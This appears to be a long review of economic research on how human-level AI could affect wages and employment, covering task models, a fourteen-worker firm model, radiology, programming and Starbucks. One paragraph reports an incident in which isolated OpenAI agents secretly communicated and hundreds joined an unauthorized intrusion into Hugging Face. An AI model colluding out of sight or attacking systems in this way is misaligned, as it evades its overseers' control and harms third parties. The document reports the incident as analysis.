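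Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like the abrupt case. He cites the high pay of workers whose jobs AI cannot yet do, such as builders on data center projects, who earn about 32% more than other construction workers. That premium may just reflect a building boom, which is itself a sign that compute is scarce. Restrepo suggests that demand for compute from the most valuable uses, such as science, could keep AI out of much of the economy for a while. Thompson and colleagues seem right to expect a mixture, with capabilities limiting some tasks and compute limiting others.

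### Three objections

Thompson and colleagues, who discussed Restrepo's paper at the conference where it was presented, first object to its assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling both labor and compute doubles output. But growth also needs inputs such as rare earth minerals, which neither people nor AI can simply make more of. Restrepo's results would require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labor.

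The assumption also applies to consumption, because the same formula describes both what the economy makes and how much people value it. It implies that someone who is a hundred times richer buys a hundred times as much of everything. In reality, people shift their spending towards things like healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer. If they want humans to provide some of these, the labor share could fall more slowly than in the model, or settle above zero.

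Their second objection is that Restrepo's claim that workers gain rests on comparing full automation with an economy that has no compute at all, when today's workers already benefit from computers. In the two-good example, the wage is 0.8 pairs with no AI, almost four when AI can only write reports, and 1.33 when it can do everything. Full automation therefore raises the pay of a worker who starts at 0.8 but cuts the pay of one who starts at almost four by about two-thirds. Thompson and colleagues add that, historically, wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

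I think this is the most damaging of their objections, because it holds even if everything else in the model is right.

The third is that the model takes the growth of compute as given. Thompson and colleagues point out that annual improvements in microprocessor performance slowed from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although improvement has slowed less for the parallel chips that AI uses. Once chips stop improving, doubling compute doubles its cost. The economy could then reach a point where building more compute is not worthwhile, and labor's share of income would stop falling. For instance, if machine compute stopped growing when it matched the total for human workers, labor could keep as much as half of all income.

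Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and argues that speeding up the production of compute much further would require dramatic economic changes. Better algorithms can make up for some of the slower growth in compute. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware. Limits on compute growth are a good reason to expect a slower transition, but they change the long-run outcome only if compute stops growing permanently.

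*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disagrees with Restrepo's conclusion for another reason. It argues that unchecked AI work would fill the economy with output that only looks useful, so people would still be needed to set goals, verify results and accept liability. This is plausible for AI that makes mistakes a person would catch. But human-level AI could check results as well as a typical human checker, which leaves mainly the question of who is liable.

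### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get a wider range of results by varying how many difficult tasks there are. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the compute a machine needs. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a level of complexity that rises steadily as technology advances.

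Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment in machines. Automation lowers wages by pushing workers into a shrinking set of tasks. Investment raises them, because additional machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. If automation gets too far ahead of investment, there are more workers than those tasks require. Some then have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

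Wages can fall sharply well before full automation. In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of capital for every unit of labor. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91% of them.

In the long run, wages depend on how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, some will always remain. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages then grow forever as long as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by no more than 18% a year, the rate at which capital can grow in the long run, and collapse if the share shrinks faster. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save. The human brain has finite computing power, which is a reason to expect a limit.

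They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year, never run out | Rise forever, along with output growth of about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

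The collapse in wages is consistent with Restrepo's finding that workers gain. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage under full automation is the same as it would be with no automation. Their simulations start from an economy that has already automated about 61% of tasks, where their formula gives a wage almost three times as high. Full automation therefore takes away what workers have gained from partial automation. The same proportional fall would cut the average American wage from $38.10 an hour to about $13.60. That would be a severe loss, but many people could still live on the lower wage if prices did not rise.

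Human-level AI corresponds to the cases where no tasks are left that only humans can do. Workers can therefore take little comfort from the business-as-usual scenario unless something other than technology keeps tasks for people. Korinek and Suh suggest that society might reserve some jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for humans. They also consider a government that slows automation to the pace that maximizes wage growth. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government would step in after about 14 years. Wages would then keep growing exponentially, but the country would eventually give up almost all of its potential output.

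Land can hold down wages here too. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply that receives 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines do. This happens even though there are always tasks that only people can do, because the fixed resource slows investment and automation outpaces it. If AI also automates research, faster innovation can make wages grow again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects in one model, so it is unclear which would be stronger.

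### When automation pays for itself

This automation needs investment, some of which comes from workers' savings, so it could undermine its own funding by cutting workers' incomes. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, from October 2026, defines "breakaway" as the point at which continued automation no longer depends on those savings. Suppose continued automation requires $3 trillion of investment a year, and the income from machines and AI generates $2 trillion of savings. Workers must supply the other $1 trillion. Once the income from machines and AI generates the full $3 trillion, automation can continue even if workers save nothing. An economy can reach breakaway while many tasks still require people, and total labor income may be rising or falling at that point.

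The same paper shows how total labor income could vanish while the remaining jobs stay well paid. It assumes that a job needs a person until AI can do all of its core tasks. If every job has ten core tasks and AI can do 90% of all tasks, about 65% of jobs still need a person. At 99%, only about 10% do. Close to full automation, the number of jobs and total labor income fall at roughly the same rate, so average pay per job can hold steady or rise. The labor share can go to zero both here and in Restrepo's model, but in his model nearly everyone can keep working for a wage that stops growing, while here a few people have good jobs and almost everyone else has none.

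## A fourteen-worker economy: when AI lowers pay and when it ends employment

In Restrepo's model, people keep working at whatever wage the price of compute allows, but real people might stop working if the wage is very low. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) describe a small economy in which either can happen. All three work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, and they call their results scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, not forecasts.

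The economy has fourteen people:

| Worker | Number | Coding skill | Writing skill | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

Coordinators are poor at both tasks but, like managers, help other people work together. Firms can also run any number of copies of an AI at a fixed cost of 1 per copy. Wages are in the same unit, so a wage of 2 equals the cost of two copies. Everyone has a reservation wage of 0.25.

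### Why a mixed team beats its members' scores

Each firm makes a product that needs both code and writing. Its competence, L, depends on its members' average coding skill, c, and average writing skill, w:

L = 2 / (1/c + 1/w)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either skill is low. A coder has skills of 9 and 1, which gives a competence of 1.8, and six coders together have the same competence. Three coders and three writers average 5 at both tasks, so their competence is 5, nearly three times as high, even though no worker's skills have improved.

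An AI with a skill of 3 at both tasks would therefore beat each of the fourteen people in an individual test and still be less competent than the mixed team. Adding copies of the AI does not raise its competence, because every copy has the same strengths and weaknesses.

There is some evidence that real people complement each other in this way. According to *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the team tested 100 people in six subjects for a companion essay, *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026). A person's score in one subject hardly predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. The weak link between subjects is surprising, since psychologists usually find that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. The 32% gain is much smaller than the near-tripling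 in the example, where the specialists' skills are extremely lopsided.

### Why firms stay small

If mixed teams are so productive, one giant firm might be expected to employ everyone. Bigger firms can divide work more finely, but their members also spend more time in meetings and lose more information when they hand work over. In the example, a firm with m members and average coordination C produces this much per member:

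Output per member = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(C−1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing work, which levels off quickly. The last term is the cost of coordinating, which keeps growing with size as long as C is below 1. Output per member peaks at a size of:

m* = 1.75/(1−C) − 1

When coordination is 0.75, the best firm size is six. Two mixed firms of six specialists produce 165.3 units in total, while one firm of twelve would produce 158.9. The best size rises to 34 when coordination is 0.95 and to 174 when it is 0.99. When coordination is above 1, a bigger firm always produces more per member, so there is no best size.

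The formula for m* does not include competence. A more skilled AI produces more in a firm of any size, but only better coordination makes larger firms worthwhile. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is a little "ad hoc". Their general model gives similar results under weaker assumptions, but the particular numbers depend on the formula.

A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70, less than anyone else. When she joins six specialists, the team's output rises from about 82.7 units to 91, because her coordination more than makes up for her poor coding and writing. Units sell for 0.3 each, and she earns 2.41 while each specialist earns 4.15.

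### What happens to pay as AI improves

The paper considers four kinds of AI. Minimal AGI matches the average person working alone, with a competence of 1.69 and coordination of 0.78. Supercompetent AI is better than every human at both tasks. Supercooperative AI has coordination above 1. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is both supercompetent and supercooperative.

| | AI task skill | AI coordination | Specialist pay | Coordinator pay | Specialists in work | Coordinators in work |
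|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 12 | 2 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 12 | 2 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 12 | 2 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 12 | about 1 |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | none (0.25 outside work) | 12 | 0 |

Minimal AGI cuts specialist pay by 30%, but nobody loses a job. A firm of seven AI copies makes 4.95 units per copy, so each unit costs about 0.20. Anyone can start such a firm, so competition pushes the price down from 0.30 to 0.20. A specialist added to an AI firm still does the work of 2.9 copies, so she earns 2.90. This is the same ceiling on pay as in the two-good example, c × L/A, with the price of compute fixed at 1.

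With supercompetent AI, coordinators earn more than specialists. A coordinator's own coding and writing are worth only a twelfth of a copy, or 0.08, but she also improves coordination among the copies around her, which is worth another 0.39.

The specialists move to a small "niche" market, where buyers want fewer than 200 units at any price. An AI firm is most efficient when it makes about 247 units, so AI firms in this market have to be smaller and less efficient. This leaves room for two human teams, which supply 165 of the market's 187 units even with ASI.

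But specialists earn only 0.27 with ASI and will not work for less than 0.25, so they would quit if the price of what they make fell by about another 7%. Imas and colleagues look only at AI near the threshold of superintelligence, not at what happens to employment as AI improves further. Their result is therefore weak evidence that people would keep working alongside ASI.

Minimal AGI is also much less capable than human-level AI. In this economy, typical coders have a coding skill of 9 and typical writers have a writing skill of 9, so an AI that matched professionals at every job would need 9 at both tasks and 0.97 at coordination. The paper's formulas imply that specialists would then earn roughly 0.3 to 0.4, so the supercompetent case is a better guide to their pay under human-level AI than the 30% cut.

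Most of the fall in a specialist's pay from 4.15 to 0.39 reflects cheaper output. Her pay buys 13.8 units of what the firms make without AI, and about 14 with supercompetent AI. Whether she could live on that pay depends, as in the two-good example, on the prices of the other things she needs, which the model doesn't include.

The labor share collapses much sooner than employment. In the larger of the two markets, firms can keep adding AI copies as demand grows, but the number of workers stays at fourteen. If that market were 100 times the size of the niche market, minimal AGI would earn its owners about 1,300 in rent, and the fourteen workers would earn about 37 between them. Labor's share of income would be about 3%, even though all fourteen would still have jobs.

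### When people will not work for less than 1

Imas and colleagues then raise the reservation wage from 0.25 to 1, which is also the cost of an AI copy. They give the AI a skill of 4 at both tasks and gradually improve its coordination. The coordinators are out of work throughout, but all twelve specialists have jobs at first. When AI coordination is 0.80, a specialist earns 1.14.

At about 0.85, a copy in an AI firm produces 13.8 units, as much as a specialist in a mixed human team. The copy costs 1, and the specialist will not work for less than 1. Once the AI gets any better, AI firms can undercut every human firm, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero.

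The paper does not report results for this path with the old reservation wage of 0.25, but its formulas give a minimum for specialist pay. A human team can still sell its output at the price AI firms charge, so each specialist can earn at least 13.8 divided by the output of one copy.

| AI coordination | Output per AI copy | Specialist pay if they accept 0.25 or more | Specialists in work if they insist on 1 |
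|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13.7 | at least 1.01 | 12 |
| 0.86 | 14.1 | at least 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 15.6 | at least 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 18.3 | at least 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 21.6 | at least 0.64 | 0 |

Both right-hand columns assume the same AI. When its coordination reaches 0.86, specialists who accept low pay have lost about 2% of their wage, while those who insist on a wage of at least 1 have all lost their jobs. Forecasts of mass unemployment and of low wages can therefore describe the same technology, with different assumptions about the lowest pay people will accept.

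Imas and colleagues prove a general rule for a simpler economy with one type of worker and separate human and AI firms. Everyone works if the ratio of the reservation wage to the cost of an AI copy is below the ratio of a worker's output to a copy's output, and no one works if it is above.

In practice, benefits and support from relatives can raise reservation wages, as savings do. A minimum wage can have a similar effect by stopping employers from offering less, even to people who would accept it.

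The model keeps the reservation wage fixed at 1 while prices fall, which probably makes the loss of jobs look more abrupt than it would be. A wage of 1 bought 3.3 units of the firms' output before AI, and it buys 13.8 by the time the specialists lose their jobs. A worker who cares about what her pay can buy might well accept less than 1 at that point, unless her rent and food cost as much as before.

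### Gradual and sudden job losses

Employment can also fall gradually. In another example with a reservation wage of 1, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while the AI's task skill rises from 3 to 3.4. No human-only firms remain, and one firm in the niche market employs specialists alongside AI. That firm has about 4.6 specialists at the start (the model allows fractions of a worker), 2.4 when the AI's skill reaches 3.15, and none at about 3.3.

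Whether AI replaces people gradually or suddenly depends on whether it is profitable to mix the two in one firm. In this firm, specialists raise the average task skill, and their weaker coordination does little harm because the small market keeps the firm to about eleven members. The firm replaces them gradually as the AI's skill improves. In the sudden case, people and AI work in separate firms that compete on cost, so an improvement in the AI too small to show up on a benchmark can put every human firm out of business.

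Alex Imas wrote on Substack in November 2026 that AI's impact "will likely show up in wages before market structure or employment". The model behaves this way when pay starts far above the reservation wage, for example when people earn 4.15 but would accept 0.25. But in the gradual example, pay stays at 1 while the firm's last 4.6 specialists lose their jobs, so wages alone would not reveal the losses.

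The paper's evidence on young workers fits his claim poorly. Studies it cites by Brynjolfsson, Hosseini, Azar and others found that junior employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 7.7–19%, while starting pay fell by only 4.2%. These figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that employers have cut junior hiring more than junior pay. Imas and colleagues argue that junior employment fell because AI can most easily match what junior workers do, whereas senior workers are still better at coordinating.

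### How well do AI agents coordinate?

Today's AI can beat experts at many individual tasks without having much effect on total employment. The paper attributes this to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) still working together badly. It cites Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found that teams of agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, often because they lost information when handing work over. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that adding agents made performance 39–70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Both studies tested models that are now old.

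Toby Ord's 2026 estimate is more useful because it measures how output grows with team size. It puts AI coordination between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40–60%. Imas and colleagues note that this probably understates the value of AI teams, since it ignores how much faster a team can finish. The estimate is well below the 0.85 at which the specialists lost their jobs, but that threshold comes from an invented economy and is not a target for real AI.

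The paper also cites an incident from July 2026, in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper presents this as a breakdown in coordination, because the agents shared false beliefs and were not doing their assigned work. The incident could equally be evidence that agents can already coordinate in large numbers, though not on what their developers want.

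Other research is more hopeful about cooperation among agents. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid for the chance to act, gain or lose virtual money depending on what they contribute, and gradually specialize. The researchers used it on problems in mathematics, finance and hardware design, and concluded that better coordination rules, as well as stronger individual models, could make groups of agents more capable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and treats coordination among many AGI agents as a plausible route to superintelligence. If agents learn to specialize, human teams would lose some of their advantage in the example, where every AI copy has the same skills.

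## Radiologists and programmers: two jobs whose central task AI can do

AI can now do much of the central work of radiologists and programmers, interpreting medical scans and writing code, at a professional level. So far, that has not been enough to make either of these well-paid jobs disappear. Radiologists' pay is very high, and the number of programmers in the United States is still growing, although young programmers are finding it harder to get hired.

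### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, he expected deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, to do the job better than people within five to ten years. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. The argument seemed sound because finding disease in an image is a kind of prediction, and deep learning was quickly getting better at that.

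Ten years later, radiology is one of the best-paid careers in medicine. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that radiologists in the United States earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. CNN cites data from the job site Indeed showing more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, only about half a percent a year, compared with 3% over the decade for all occupations.

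Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would become good at reading images from his advice, and the prediction has held up much better. Some AI tools now interpret images as well as trained radiologists or better, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The magazine puts the human error rate at 3–5% of diagnostic images, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology.

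The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening on about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored every scan for risk, then two radiologists read each of the riskiest scans and one read each of the others. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

But a radiologist still looked at every scan. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that even an AI that is more accurate on average will make some mistakes a person would not, so radiologists end up checking its decisions. Fully automatic reading exists for narrow uses. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report, without a radiologist, on chest X-rays that show nothing abnormal. Rules about who may sign a report and the threat of malpractice suits also keep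 radiologists involved, however accurate the software is.

Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which scan a patient needs, discuss findings with other doctors and carry out procedures such as biopsies, but Hinton's advice took only scan reading into account.

### Programmers' jobs by age

Programming is a harder test of whether jobs survive, because most code does not need a licensed person's signature.

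In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) found that employment in US occupations where programming is an important skill grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards. Some of this slowdown could have come from trouble in the industries that employ programmers, so they estimated how many programmers there would have been if their share of each industry's workforce had stayed the same. Compared with that estimate, growth slowed by about 3 percentage points a year.

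Changes in employment differ greatly by age group within this total. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which tracks employment at a sample of firms, shows that since ChatGPT's release employment has fallen sharply among software developers aged 22–25, fallen slightly among those a little older, and grown among the rest.

The best-known study of this pattern, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), covers many occupations besides programming. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The study divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or do. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service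 representatives, and the least exposed includes cleaners and plumbers.

Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three fifths it rose by about 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). That gap was 15% in July 2025. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

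The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to improve their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from textbooks, which is most of what beginners have, than knowledge gained from experience.

Base pay hardly changed with exposure to AI, which does not fit Alex Imas's prediction that AI would affect wages before employment. But this comparison leaves out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed jobs, so it could miss some of the wage adjustment.

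### Why layoffs are a poor measure

Firms cut young workers' employment mainly by hiring fewer of them. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in the occupations most exposed to AI than in those with little exposure.

Layoff counts miss this almost completely. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That total is about 0.13% of the roughly 160 million US jobs.

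Even this small number may be too high, because companies have reasons to blame AI for layoffs. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that some of these layoffs seem to reflect overhiring during the pandemic or a need for cash to invest in AI. But the count leaves out every job that a company decided not to fill. Firms might prefer to shrink this way, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, because firing people is expensive, hurts morale, and loses the experience that helps a firm use AI well. Waiting for people to leave achieves the same reduction in a few years.

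### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their results do not establish cause and effect, and there are good reasons to take this warning seriously.

One is timing. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations was already falling by then. AI was also much less capable in 2022. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added their broadest set of controls in an earlier update, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024.

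Interest rates alone are not a convincing explanation, though. After adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to rates, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations is still about 18 percentage points. The gap also kept growing after rates peaked.

Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline afterwards was likely. But by November 2022, before the 18-point fall, they had already returned to about their 2018–2019 position relative to the least exposed occupations.

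Education is a more serious problem. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. Comparing occupations with similar proportions of graduates cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. But if AI is especially good at what universities teach, this comparison also removes part of AI's real effect.

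The payroll data may also overstate the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points, for professional, information and financial services, the industries where one would expect AI to matter most.

Evidence from individual firms is mixed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a US study in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. A Danish study found the same pattern by age, but that pattern was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its workers to use AI.

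AI has probably caused some of the decline in entry-level hiring, especially since 2024, but 19% is not a reliable estimate of its effect.

### More code, few more releases

Programmers who use AI write much more code, but firms still need many programmers, partly because writing code is only one step in producing software. A developer saves a set of changes as a "commit", then submits related changes as a "pull request" for colleagues to review. Eventually the team packages the software as a release for users.

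*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured each of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

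| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links, tasks that hold back total output because doing more of the other tasks cannot make up for them. Suppose a release takes 40 hours of writing code and 60 hours of planning, reviewing and testing. If AI writes the code instantly, each release still takes 60 hours, so the same team can produce only 67% more releases.

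It is also unclear how much people wanted the extra software. The number of new apps has grown in most of the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any. The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, which could provide much of the benefit.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average for active developers had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The study's more cautious estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone at the company, is that AI raised output by 46%.

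The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance.

Reviewers could not keep up, because the company had about three times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from 19%. Human reviews also became less thorough, with the share of pull requests with a written comment from a person falling from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. This is a crude measure of quality, but it gives no sign that less human review did much harm.

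*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. Other developers insist that a person must remain accountable at every step.

### Why automating one task can make the others more valuable

In many jobs, one badly done task spoils the rest. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a programmer whose code only partly works. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

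Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, use the model to show how automation can raise a worker's income. In the model, the quality of a product is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among them. When a machine takes over one task, she can spend more time on the others and do them better.

Suppose a radiologist has ten hours to read a set of scans and advise the patients' doctors, and each hour she spends on a task adds 10 percentage points to its quality. If she spends five hours on each task, both reach 50%, and the quality of the result is 50% × 50%, or 25%. If a perfect result is worth $400, hers is worth $100.

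Now suppose a $20 machine can read the scans at 50% quality, which is no better than she did. She spends all ten hours on advice, which reaches 100%, so the result is worth $200 and her work is worth $180 after the cost of the machine. A machine that reached only 40% would also be worth using, because the result would be worth $160, or $140 after the machine's cost.

This is why Gans and Goldfarb think common measures of AI exposure overstate displacement. These measures roughly add up the tasks AI can do, so a radiologist with half her tasks automated looks halfway to losing her job, even though her work in the example has become 80% more valuable.

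The gain is not guaranteed. If many radiologists get the same machine, the price of their service may fall. Firms may also give AI tasks that people still do better. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models AI that carries out several consecutive steps. If AI is good at the first and third steps, a firm might let it do the second as well, because handing the work to a person and back again costs more than the person's better work is worth.

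### When cheaper work creates more of it

Automation can also preserve jobs by making a service cheaper, so people buy more of it. Employment in radiology is the number of scans multiplied by the labor each scan takes. If AI halves the labor per scan, a hospital with 100 radiologists needs only 50 for the same number of scans. It keeps all 100 only if the number of scans at least doubles. In the Swedish trial, AI reduced readings by 44%, so breast screening would have to grow by about 79% to require the same amount of reading.

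Lower prices alone are unlikely to produce that much growth in radiology, because the radiologist's time is only part of the cost of a scan. Suppose a scan costs $200, of which $50 pays for the radiologist. Halving her time saves $25, which lowers the price by 12.5%. The number of scans would have to double in response to that discount, and many patients would not notice it because an insurer pays the bill.

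Radiologists interviewed by CNN instead attribute the growing demand to an aging population and doctors' greater use of imaging. These trends would have created work for radiologists even without AI. The profession's success since 2016 is therefore weak evidence that automation creates its own demand.

Software is a better candidate, since programmers' pay makes up much more of its cost. Crane and Soto explain that when software gets cheaper, firms need fewer programmers if customers want only slightly more of it, but more programmers if customers want much more. They think the second outcome is more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products.

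The evidence so far is mixed. Use of new apps has not grown, but the company that doubled its pull requests had plenty of features to build and bugs to fix. SIEPR reports that job postings for software developers have also grown faster than those for other occupations over the past year.

### When AI can do every task

Both mechanisms depend on a task that AI cannot do as well or as cheaply as a person. Suppose machines can now both read scans and advise doctors perfectly, at $20 per task. The radiologist can do either task just as well if she spends all ten hours on it, but this saves the hospital only the $20 a machine would cost for that task. Her ten hours are therefore worth $20, down from $180 when AI could do only half her job.

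Extra demand does not help the radiologist much either. If the number of scans grows tenfold, the hospital can buy ten times as much computing power. Demand would raise her pay only if it made computing power more expensive, as in Noah Smith's argument about comparative advantage.

These two occupations are therefore weak evidence on whether human-level AI would displace human labor fully or only partially. One would expect rising pay and steady employment at this stage in either case. Horses also kept some of their work for decades after the tractor arrived, and in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise most of the way to full automation before they collapse.

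The record is more useful as evidence about the transition. It gives good reason to doubt forecasts that a job will disappear soon after AI masters its main task, and it suggests that beginners will have trouble getting hired long before experienced workers lose their jobs. That could become a problem for everyone in the occupation, because experienced workers all start as beginners.

The most relevant evidence comes from tasks that AI can already do and that people could still be paid to do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the code review in less than a year. In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. Some of this difference is due to the greater harm a missed cancer can do. But if AI eventually makes fewer serious mistakes than radiologists in every part of their job, their work will continue only if patients, laws or insurers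 still require a human.

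## Baristas, athletes and therapists: demand for human providers

Some customers may pay extra for a human provider even when an AI does every task equally well. Suppose an hour with an AI tutor costs $2, and a family would pay $30 more for a human who teaches equally well. The human tutor can charge up to $32. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the AI's price drops to 20 cents, but the human tutor can still charge up to $30.20. In the two-good example, where customers cared only about the reports and repairs themselves, the same fall in the price of computing would cut a worker's pay by 90%.

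Alex Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, he argues that this sector could employ a lot of people in rich countries even if machines can make everything else. He claims that labor's share of income will stay well above zero, but not that it will stay as high as it is now.

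### Starbucks puts baristas back

Imas's main example is Starbucks, because machines can easily make coffee. The company automated more of the work and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas.

The company's own account largely agrees. In Starbucks' *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Brian Niccol said the company had spent a couple of years removing labor from its stores in the hope that equipment would make up for it, which it did not. Starbucks then tried a new staffing plan in 700 stores and reported faster service, better contact with customers and more sales. It also brought back ceramic mugs and comfortable seats, and baristas began writing notes on cups. Niccol has ruled out robot baristas, which he thinks would take "the soul out of the experience", according to Free Press Journal's *Will Starbucks Automate Using AI & Have Fewer Staff In Stores?*

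But Niccol also said that extra staff sped up service more than equipment did. That is a reason to hire people only while machines are worse at the job, so it would disappear with human-level AI and capable robots.

Imas's claim that Starbucks is rolling automation back is also too strong. The company paused some equipment for cold drinks and food, but it kept installing new coffee brewers and began using an algorithm to decide which order baristas should make next. Average waits in the test cafés fell by two minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that Starbucks also gave baristas an AI assistant and cut the menu by 30%.

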